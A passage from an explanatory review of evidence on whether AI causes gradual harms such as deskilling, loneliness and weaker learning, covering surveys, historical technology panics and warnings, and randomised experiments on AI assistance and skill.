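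The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked physicians about skill loss in three groups. 28% were concerned about losing skills themselves, choosing 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. About 40% were concerned about their colleagues, and 70% about medical students and junior doctors in training. The figure rose to 88% when the association counted everyone who was at least mildly concerned about any skill loss, so the reported level of concern depends on whose skills are included and how much concern counts.

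Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Wolters Kluwer's survey reached 203 doctors and 152 nurses, so even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 6 points for the doctors' figure and 7 for the nurses'. The difference between the two professions could easily be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer also sells reference tools to hospitals, so it has a commercial interest in how they choose AI. The American Medical Association's question about skills had 1,163 answers, so its percentages are more precise, but they measure worry and cannot show whether anyone's skills have declined.

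### Whether people think AI harms others more

Psychologists use the term *third-person effect* for people's tendency to think that media influence others more than themselves. Similarly, in a survey of 1,004 Americans by Chung, Kim and colleagues (*I see a double-edged sword*, 2025), respondents expected to benefit more from ChatGPT than other people would, and thought themselves better at using it critically. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023), participants rated how much automated accounts influenced themselves and others, before and after encountering bots posing as humans. Both times, they thought the bots influenced other people more. After the encounter, both ratings were higher and the gap between them was slightly wider.

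The pattern isn't universal. In *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, Fu and Li (2026) collected 726 questionnaires about misinformation made with AI, and respondents recognised that it easily influenced them too. None of these results shows which estimate is wrong, because people might underrate the effect on themselves, exaggerate the effect on others, or do both. Researchers did measure the influence in the autocomplete experiment, and most people missed the effect on themselves.

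The physicians' answers are not necessarily the same mistake, even though they are one another's colleagues and cannot all be safer than average. A doctor with 25 colleagues might reasonably worry that two or three of them will lose skills without thinking that most will. Concern about trainees may also be sensible, because they have not yet learned the skills that experienced doctors can fall back on. Physicians early in their careers were also more worried about their own skills (35%) than those who had practised for over 30 years (21%). People often give gloomier survey answers about others than about themselves, and the difference matters even more for questions about society as a whole.

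### Loneliness and the direction of cause

Self-reports are probably the best available measure of loneliness, since loneliness is a feeling, but it is hard to work out what caused it. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey for the news site 404 Media of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion. Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

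Loneliness could lead young people to AI friends, AI friends could make them lonelier, or something else could cause both. Gallup's researchers found, for example, that young people without a trusted adult outside the family were especially likely to have none of the kinds of friendship in the study. Someone in that position might be lonely and turn to a chatbot without the chatbot making anything worse. The researchers say their findings cannot show which explanation is right. The survey measured each person only once, so it doesn't even show whether the loneliness or the AI friend came first.

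Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to Moen's summary for the app company Veisund, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more. This is consistent with a vicious circle but doesn't establish one, because a divorce or a move to a new city could make someone use a chatbot more at first and feel lonelier as the months pass.

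National trends have the same problem. The polling company YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while people were using chatbots in increasingly personal ways. This doesn't prove that chatbots relieve loneliness, just as the Gallup survey doesn't prove that they cause it. Only 15% of Australians said they had ever shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot. For those conversations to explain the whole 10-point fall, about two-thirds of the people who had them would have to have been lonely in September and stopped being lonely as a result. That seems unlikely, and the two surveys also took place in different seasons.

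A randomised experiment can separate the effect of AI from the reasons people use it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for one day, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help with things they would normally have given to AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they started using AI again.

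The participants still reported their own loneliness, but random assignment made the two groups comparable, so their answers could show an effect that no participant could have identified alone. But they knew which group they were in, and people who agree to give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better. The result also doesn't settle the question about AI friends, because 84% of the participants used AI most often for productivity.

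## Beliefs about social decline and the record of past alarms

Some claims about gradual harm concern society as a whole, such as the claim that AI is making people less honest or less kind. Opinion polls are poor evidence for these claims, because most people thought society was in moral decline long before chatbots existed. Sceptics often answer fears about AI by citing past panics over radio or comic books. Others point to leaded petrol and asbestos, where the warnings were right and governments took decades to act.

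### Seventy years of reported moral decline

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) gathered 177 questions about whether other people's morals had changed. Pollsters had put these questions to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority said that morals had got worse, and the proportion who said so did not reliably rise or fall over the 70 years. Answers from 59 other countries were similar.

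If morals had been falling all that time, people's descriptions of daily life should have got worse too. Mastroianni and Gilbert checked this with 107 survey questions about the present, such as "Were you treated with respect all day yesterday?" Pollsters had asked each one at least twice, ten or more years apart, and about 4.5 million people had answered between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers. Mastroianni told Nautilus that about 90% of people say every year that they were treated with respect the day before. In laboratory games where two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat, cooperation rose between 1956 and 2017, although most people believe it fell.

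### Why the past looks better

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases together create an impression of decline. The news reports plenty of bad behaviour, and people pay more attention to it than to good behaviour, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, which makes the past seem better than it was. Someone may be shaken by a robbery in today's news but will probably have forgotten it in 20 years.

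If this is right, people should see less decline among those they know personally, whom they mostly see behaving well. They should also see less decline in the years before their own birth, because they have no memories from then to fade. Both predictions held. In one study, 283 Americans used a seven-point scale to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in 2005 and in 2020. They rated people in general 0.36 points lower in 2020 than in 2005, but rated the people they had known in both years 0.23 points higher.

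In another study, 387 Americans rated how moral people were at different times. The average rating was 4.27 for people in 2021, 4.96 for people in the year the participant turned 20, and 5.13 for people in the year the participant was born. For 20 and 40 years before the participant's birth, the averages were 5.14 and 5.05. Participants seemed to believe that morals began to decline at about the time they were born, whatever their age. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) describes a replication with 533 people that reproduced all four of the study's findings.

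Successful predictions don't prove that the two biases cause the illusion, as Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge. *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people may instead judge every decade by the morals they grew up with. Someone born in 1940, who learned that morality meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage, would be right to think that Americans had moved away from it. Judging this way would also make the decline seem to begin at birth, but people who did so should rate the decades before their birth lower too. Ratings for 40 years before birth were about 0.09 points lower than ratings for 20 years before birth in both the original study and the repeat, but neither study could distinguish the difference from chance.

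Complaints about AI can be mistaken in at least two ways. A teacher who says that pupils have become lazy since they got chatbots may be misremembering earlier pupils. Or she may remember them correctly but judge today's pupils by a standard, such as neat handwritten drafts, that matters less than it did.

### Did morals really hold steady?

The evidence that people always perceive a decline is much stronger than the evidence that there hasn't been one. Astral Codex Ten points out that most of the questions about the present cover only about 2000 to 2015, which may be too short a time for a slow decline to show. In one of the longer series, from the General Social Survey in the United States, the share of people saying that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Pew Research Center (2025) also found 34% in its own 2023–24 poll.

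Mastroianni and Gilbert's measure can make such a fall look negligible because it compares the differences between years with the differences between individual people, who disagree a great deal in any one year. Suppose the share of people who say yes to a question about trust falls steadily from 45% to 30%. The yearly shares then have a variance (the average squared distance from their mean) of 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. The individual answers, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, have a variance of about 0.23. So the year explains 0.0019 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.8%, of the variation, although trust has fallen by a third. By the same arithmetic, if the year explains 0.3% of the variation in answers to an evenly divided question, the share who say yes could have risen or fallen by 9 percentage points.

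However, trust can fall without morals getting worse. The magazine The Argument points out that people can think their neighbours are moral without trusting them, citing Indonesia, where 92% of people say their fellow citizens have good morals. People may also trust strangers less because they see more crime on television. The surveys are good evidence against a steep, steady decline in everyday kindness, but they don't rule out a modest decline in some things and an improvement in others.

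### Asking about the present

Researchers can avoid memory bias by asking people about the present every year, in the same words. A school authority worried about chatbots could ask teachers each spring how many of their pupils wrote a full page in class that week without help.

Reports about the present are still subjective, and their meaning can change. Mastroianni and Gilbert point out that people in Los Angeles might have called traffic heavy in both 1942 and 2022, although there was far more of it in 2022. They respond that most of their questions were about specific acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue, whose meaning has hardly changed. That is a good reason to ask about acts rather than impressions, but some of their questions weren't about specific acts. Astral Codex Ten notes that 37% of Americans are afraid to walk alone near their homes at night, compared with 34%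 in the 1960s, even though the rate of violent crime is about 2.5 times as high. Many people have moved to safer suburbs since then. Steady answers can therefore hide a real change, especially if what people consider normal shifts too.

### Radio, comics and television

People often blame a new technology for the decline they perceive. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. In 1941 Preston concluded that more than half of them were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous and slept worse. But nervous children may have been drawn to the dramas, or trouble at home may have caused both. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940, so almost any change in childhood over those years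 would have coincided with the spread of radio, whether or not radio caused it.

Orben describes a cycle that begins when people start to worry about a new technology, often because they link it to a problem already in the news, such as youth crime. Politicians win attention by taking up the cause, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, so they first ask whether the technology harms children in general, and only later which children it affects, through what content and in what circumstances. Before they have finished, a newer technology arrives, and the worry and the research move on to it.

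In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books contributed to delinquency, and his work helped bring in laws restricting them. Young people's aggression remained a problem, and later critics blamed it on television, then video games.

Orben thinks research keeps starting over mainly because scientists have little theory that carries over from one technology to the next. A finding that "radio" makes children nervous doesn't help someone studying phones, whereas a finding about how exciting stories at bedtime affect sleep would have applied to television and phones as well. Orben therefore wants researchers to study particular uses of a technology.

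According to Orben, people stopped worrying about radio and comics because newer technologies took their place, not because evidence had shown that radio and comics were harmless. The fact that these fears faded therefore does not show that they were false alarms. This history is a good reason not to take intense public worry as evidence of harm, but a weaker reason to assume that the worry is mistaken.

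### Warnings that people heeded too late

An expert accurately predicted the gradual harm from leaded petrol. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that General Motors adopted a lead additive in the 1920s to stop its engines from knocking. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the danger. The United States and Europe took another 50 to 70 years to phase it out. At the peak in the mid-1970s, cars released about 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air each year. Lead damages children's brains, mostly permanently, even at levels that cause no obvious symptoms.

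The first deaths were from acute poisoning. In 1924 at least 11 workers who made the additive died, some after violent hallucinations, and New York banned leaded petrol. The industry then had to persuade people that the additive was dangerous only in factories. With money from General Motors, a government bureau had tested exhaust fumes on animals and reported no risk to the public. Critics objected that the tests were unlikely to detect a slow poison because they used too few animals for too short a time. Even so, almost nobody outside the industry studied the question for decades.

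The lack of a baseline also helped hide the harm. Industry researchers called the amount of lead in people's bodies normal, and it was typical, because everyone was breathing the same air. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that the amount was hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. Yearly measurements then made the connection with petrol much easier to see. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that from 1976 the lead in Americans' blood fell closely in step with the use of lead in petrol. If someone had begun such measurements in 1925, the rise would have been visible too.

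Warnings about asbestos went unheeded for even longer. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible one to 1898. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S* credits it to Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, and says the United States took 126 years to heed it. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, quote a former chief medical inspector of factories who wrote in 1934 that opportunities to discover and prevent the disease "were badly missed".

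Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after people breathe in the dust, but ignorance of the danger explains only some of the delay. In the 1990s and 2000s, long after scientists had shown that asbestos was deadly, industry groups were still trying to discredit the research. A gradual harm is easier to deny than an explosion, and companies that profit from a product have a reason to deny that it is harmful.

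### How many alarms were false?

Critics of regulation argue that the opposite mistake is common, and that governments often act against dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for such cases in a chapter for the European Environment Agency. They found 88 alarms that someone had called false, many of them in books attacking overregulation, and compared each with the scientific evidence. The entries in their list add up as follows:

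| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in preserved meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

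The other three genuine false alarms concerned irradiated food, a maize disease and swine flu. The swine flu case was the most harmful. In 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The American government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, including six deaths, and the disorder was more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner still hesitate to call the programme a mistake. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, and officials could not have known that it would disappear.

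Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". Their count weakens the critics' case, since more than a quarter of the alarms that people had picked out as false were true. But it doesn't show that false alarms are rare. To count as false, an alarm had to lead to regulation, and later evidence had to give at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. This excludes the MMR scare, in which parents left their children unvaccinated because of a link that large studies did not find. The 32 uncertain cases may include many more false alarms. Some of Hansen and Tickner's verdicts are also disputable. They treat the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US food regulator classes it as generally safe.

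### Why the record gives no base rate for AI

To judge how likely a new alarm is to be true, it would help to know the base rate, which is the share of all past alarms that were true. The well-known cases can't provide one because they aren't a representative sample. Suppose scientists and campaigners issue 1,000 warnings and 50 are right. Historians cover 30 of the right ones because people died, and 30 of the wrong ones because they now seem funny. A reader of those histories would think that half of all warnings are right, when the true figure is 5%. With different numbers, the same selection could make warnings look less reliable than they are.

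According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University checked how 31 health alarms from 1948 to 1971 had turned out. He tried to avoid hindsight by using a list that another researcher had compiled in 1977. He found that 18 of the alarms were valid and 13 were not. The alarms were not a random sample, since each had already become a public controversy, but even if they were, the confidence interval for the share that were valid would run from about 41% to 75%.

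It is also unclear which past alarms resemble those about AI. Scientists could measure lead in blood, but they can't measure a person's judgement as directly. AI has prompted many separate alarms, and a fear about elections could prove false while a fear about doctors' skills proves true. Mazur's results may be more useful for deciding which warnings to examine first. Warnings that came from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often valid than those from government agencies or campaigners, and the amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to how likely it was to be valid.

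### Social media and teenagers

Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and in 2026 they still disagree. The psychologist Jean Twenge blames smartphones and social media for a decline in American teenagers' mental health that began in the early 2010s. Orben and Andrew Przybylski replied in 2019 with an analysis of surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, in which digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Twenge and others objected that combining all kinds of screen use hid a stronger link between social media and depression in girls.

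A figure as small as 0.4% can still matter, just as the 0.8% figure corresponded to a large fall in trust. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users of social media and half are light users, and 10% of the whole group have seriously low well-being. If well-being follows a bell curve and social media use explains 0.4% of the variation in it, about 11% of heavy users have seriously low well-being, compared with 9% of light users. Across millions of teenagers, that difference would be a serious harm if social media caused it, but not if unhappy teenagers simply spent more time online.

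Comparing heavy and light users could also miss the main effect. If a girl's friends stop meeting in person because they are all online, she may become lonelier even if she has no account. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with a whole school without social media, which is much harder to find than a teenager who doesn't use it. National trends cover whole groups, but many other things could explain them, including changes in how willing teenagers are to report distress.

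Governments have begun to act without waiting for agreement. In December 2025 Australia started requiring major social media platforms to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The law should eventually provide better evidence than another survey of users, because it changes what whole groups of friends can do at the same time. But some teenagers will get round the ban, and others may spend the time talking to chatbots instead, so researchers will have to separate the effects of less social media use from those of more chatbot use.

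## Controlled experiments on skill, learning and persistence

Researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. This lets them find out how people manage without the technology, and it doesn't require a national ban. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, as it did in the experiment on loneliness.

Giving everyone the same test also matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. The exams also differed from the assignments in format, stakes and timing, so nobody can tell from the gap how much was due to AI or whether the students had learned little.

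### Maths practice with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised alone, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others also had an open chatbot based on the model GPT-4, which would give them an answer if they asked. The rest had a guided tutor based on the same model. Its instructions contained the correct solutions and directed it to give hints instead of answers.

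An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the average for the textbook group and the estimated effect of each kind of AI, which together give these scores:

| Kind of practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used textbooks. The 95% confidence interval for that loss runs from about 3% to 30%, so the loss was probably real but could have been small. Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as the textbook group, with an interval from 9% worse to 7% better.

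A school that looked only at practice work would have concluded that both tools were very successful. The pupils also misjudged the effect, and those with the tutor thought it had improved their exam results.

When the researchers asked the open chatbot "What is the answer?", as pupils often did, it was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues think the exam loss is more likely to have come from pupils copying answers, and so missing the practice, than from the chatbot's mistakes teaching them the wrong method. Most of those mistakes were errors of logic, but the exam loss was not clearly larger on the kinds of problem where the chatbot made them.

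### Engineers learning a new tool

Adults also have to learn new things at work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 software engineers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Then they all took a quiz without AI.

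The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, as Lenharo reported. *Cohen's d*, a common measure of such gaps, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Here it was 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average engineer in the AI group scored below about three-quarters of the other group. For the Turkish pupils with the open chatbot, d was only about 0.2.

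The engineers' result is much less precise, though. With 52 people, the data are compatible with a gap of about 4 to 30 percentage points, or a d from 0.2 to 1.3. An earlier pilot with 20 people produced a d of 1.7. Shen and Tamkin assumed the true effect was half as large when they planned the main trial, because pilots often overestimate effects.

AI didn't save a statistically significant amount of time, partly because some engineers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. Engineers without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one), and the gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors. This fits the idea that people learn a tool partly by fixing their own mistakes.

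The engineers' scores seemed to depend on how they used AI. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. But these groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. The same doubt applies to a result in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. They may have asked because they found the puzzles harder.

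### Giving up sooner

People may also stop trying when they lose AI help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. The reading experiment took about 13 minutes. After a warm-up question, one group answered five questions with a chatbot available and then three without it, while the other answered all eight without AI. The second group had a panel of test-taking tips beside the first five questions but not the last three, so both groups lost something from the screen.

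On the last three questions, the people who had just lost the chatbot were right 76% of the time, compared with 89% for the others (d = 0.42, interval 0.11 to 0.73). They skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% (d = 0.42, interval 0.11 to 0.72). If skipped questions counted as wrong, skipping accounts for about half of the gap in accuracy.

Five questions are too few for adults to lose their reading skills or learn much, so the most likely explanation is that people put in less effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that after people watch AI finish a task in seconds, they feel that doing it themselves takes unreasonably long. The participants also received only $3.40 for taking part, which gave them little reason to persist.

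One of the fractions experiments gave a similar but less clear result. Participants who had asked the AI for answers did worse on the final test than they had at the start, and worse than everyone else. Their rate of skipping rose by 11 percentage points between the two tests, compared with 6 points for people without AI and 4 for those who had asked for hints. The difference from the people without AI just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants had again chosen how to use the AI.

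Participants took all these tests immediately after losing access to the AI. Nobody knows whether they would still have given up sooner the next morning, or whether giving up sooner becomes a habit for people who use AI every day.

### The essay study with brain recordings

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions while electrodes recorded electrical activity in their brains. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, meaning that signals from different parts of the brain were less closely linked. They also struggled to quote from their own essays. The study attracted a lot of attention that year, but other scientists warned against reading too much into it, as Scientific American's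 *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported.

Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users had reduced brain connectivity in some frequency bands. The study's subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", and the paper concludes that ChatGPT users underperformed over four months.

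The evidence from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* is weak. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About 100 would have given the more usual 80% chance, but with the study's 54 participants the chance was only about even. The original researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without clearly explaining how they had guarded against false positives. At the 5% level, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 false positives by chance alone.

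The fourth session matters most for lasting harm but is the hardest to interpret. Participants returned to topics they had already written about, and everyone switched tools, so familiarity with the topic could have caused the changes in their brain activity. The paper also contradicts itself about which of the two groups in that session was better at quoting. Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity can reflect a different strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking.

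ChatGPT users' trouble quoting their essays in the earlier sessions is easier to believe, but it happened because people find it hard to quote sentences they didn't write. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those with no tools, which counts against the idea that any outside help builds up cognitive debt. This study can't establish whether writing with ChatGPT for years is harmful.

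### Experiments that found no loss, or a gain

AI can also help people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to do maths problems with no hints, hints written by human tutors or hints written by ChatGPT. People given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none. People given the human hints did not, but the difference between the two kinds of hint was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT is the better tutor. ChatGPT only supplied hints here, so it is closer to the guided tutor in Turkey than to the open chatbot.

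AI sometimes helps people while they use it but makes no detectable difference afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues that found this. The participants neither lost skill nor carried over anything they had learned.

Some benefits of using AI at work may last when the tool is unavailable. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. When it broke down, those who had been using it kept some of that gain, perhaps because they had learned good replies from it. This evidence is weaker than the school experiment's because the study followed the tool's introduction at one company and wasn't a randomised test of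 what agents remembered.

Tsipursky suggests that the results may differ because a support agent can adapt a suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and do better on the next call, whereas a pupil who copies a solution gets no practice at solving the problem. That seems plausible, but it remains a guess because the two studies differ in so many other ways.

### Trials that ran for weeks or tested people later

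An exam at the end of a lesson can't show whether a loss lasts. In a longer trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, described in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, chess players trained with an AI tutor for three months. The 216 players belonged to chess clubs and about half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. All of them received automatic tips at important moments. A randomly chosen group could also ask for help at any time, including for the best next move.

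The players who could ask for help improved by 30%, and the others improved by 64%. At first the players used the extra help sparingly, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. Many knew this was bad for their chess. The gap was still there in a test some weeks after the training, so it wasn't just a brief slump in effort.

The chess trial shows that unlimited AI help can be much worse for learning than rationed help. Hamsa Bastani told the magazine that AI models "are already undermining human learning", but the trial doesn't show that because it had no group without AI. Both groups improved, and even the players with unlimited help might have learned more than they would have alone.

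Longer trials in schools have had mixed results. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two five-week trials in high-school physics with 387 students. In the smaller one, weak students did better with AI hints (d = 0.67). Average students did worse when they had ordinary workbook answers (d = −0.54), a reminder that students can skip the thinking without AI. But this trial had only 121 students, divided by ability and type of help, so each result rests on a small group.

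In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) combined AI tutoring with maths exercises in which pupils aimed for three correct answers in a row, then tested the pupils after a delay. The pupils seemed to gain, mainly on material they had practised, but the gains were only marginally significant and could be due to chance. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui that found lasting losses in how much people remembered after studying with ChatGPT.

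A long study needs a comparison group to show whether AI caused a change. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which people answered new questions just after using AI, and their accuracy declined over several weeks. Everyone in the study used AI, so the decline could have had another cause, such as boredom.

### Less learning, less effort or a lost skill

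When people score lower after losing access to AI, they may have learned less while they had it, may be trying less hard without it, or may have lost a skill they used to have. Only a lost skill is deskilling in the strict sense. The remedies differ. A pupil who learned too little about fractions needs another lesson, while someone who has stopped trying may recover after a night's sleep.

| Experiment | Less learned? | Less effort? | Existing skill lost for good? |
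|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (Bastani and colleagues) | Likely | Possible, but the exam counted towards grades | Not tested |
| Programming (Shen and Tamkin) | Likely | Possible | No, because nobody knew Trio beforehand |
| Reading (Liu and colleagues) | Unlikely in 13 minutes | Likely | Not tested |
| Essays (Kosmyna and colleagues) | Unclear | Possible | Unclear, because only 18 people switched |
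| Chess (Knowledge at Wharton) | Likely, compared with rationed help | Unlikely to last for weeks | Not tested, and both groups improved |

Researchers could separate these explanations better with small changes to the test. They could pay some people for each correct answer, and if the gap closed, effort was probably the problem. They could also retest everyone a week later and, if the gap remained, give both groups the same short refresher, since people usually relearn something faster than they learn something new.

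Testing for a lasting loss of skill takes much longer. Researchers would have to start with people who are already good at something, test them without AI, and randomly assign them to work with or without it for months. Then they would have to test both groups without AI, immediately and again after a delay. None of these experiments did all of that. They provide good evidence that AI can interfere with learning and some evidence that it can make people give up sooner, but very little evidence about whether experienced people lose their skills.

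### The disappearing comparison group

Such trials may become harder to run because fewer people are willing to work without AI. METR had this problem when it followed up its early-2025 trial, in which AI had slowed experienced programmers down. In the follow-up, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks from their own projects, again deciding at random whether they could use AI for each task.

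The ten programmers who had also taken part in the original trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved any time. METR believes that AI probably did save time, and more than estimated, because the tasks and people most likely to show a big saving were missing.

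In surveys, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another, who was used to AI, said that working without it was "like trying to get across the city walking". Some people refused to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed.

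Random assignment can't correct the bias that arises when participants choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and that AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save her 20 of her 100 hours. If she submits only the other six tasks to a trial, it will correctly show that AI saves no time on those six, but that result won't apply to her work as a whole.

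The problem could be worse in a trial of deskilling than in METR's trial of speed, because the people who have lost the most skill may be the least willing to spend months working without AI. If they stay away, the trial will understate the harm. Others may join and then break the rules by using AI. In the first pilot for the Trio experiment, 35% of the engineers in the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a recruitment platform where they could check recordings of participants' screens. Even participants who follow the rules may have used AI for years before the trial, so their results can't show how well someone who had never used it would do.

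METR proposes six ways to get better evidence:

- Run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules.
- Give everyone fixed tasks, so that nobody can hold back the ones they would hate to do by hand.
- Assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This reduces the problem of withheld tasks, but METR expects more people to refuse, and the trial would have less statistical power.
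- Study records of how programmers already use AI.
- Write better questionnaires and combine them with studies of how people spend their time.
- Test what AI agents can do by themselves.

The last three don't require anyone to give up AI, which makes them easier to carry out. But studies based on records and questionnaires again compare people who use AI a lot with people who don't, and those groups differ in other ways. A test of an AI agent doesn't measure human skill. Fixed tasks look the most promising for studying deskilling, since people would accept an hour's test without AI much more readily than months of work without it. Researchers can also compare more AI use with less, as the chess trial did. That meant no player had to train without AI, but the trial couldn't show how the players would have done without it.

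## Before-and-after studies of working professionals

Hospitals and companies often introduce an AI system for all their staff at once, and sometimes remove one. Researchers can then compare the same people's work before and after, without finding volunteers who will give up AI for months. These studies are weaker because other things change at the same time. Colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, is the best example, because three studies have reached different conclusions about whether doctors lost any skill.

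### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported the disputed fall in detection from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered four Polish centres in a trial of an AI detector that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The centres installed the detector in November and December 2021. From then on, it switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors had its help only on some days. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

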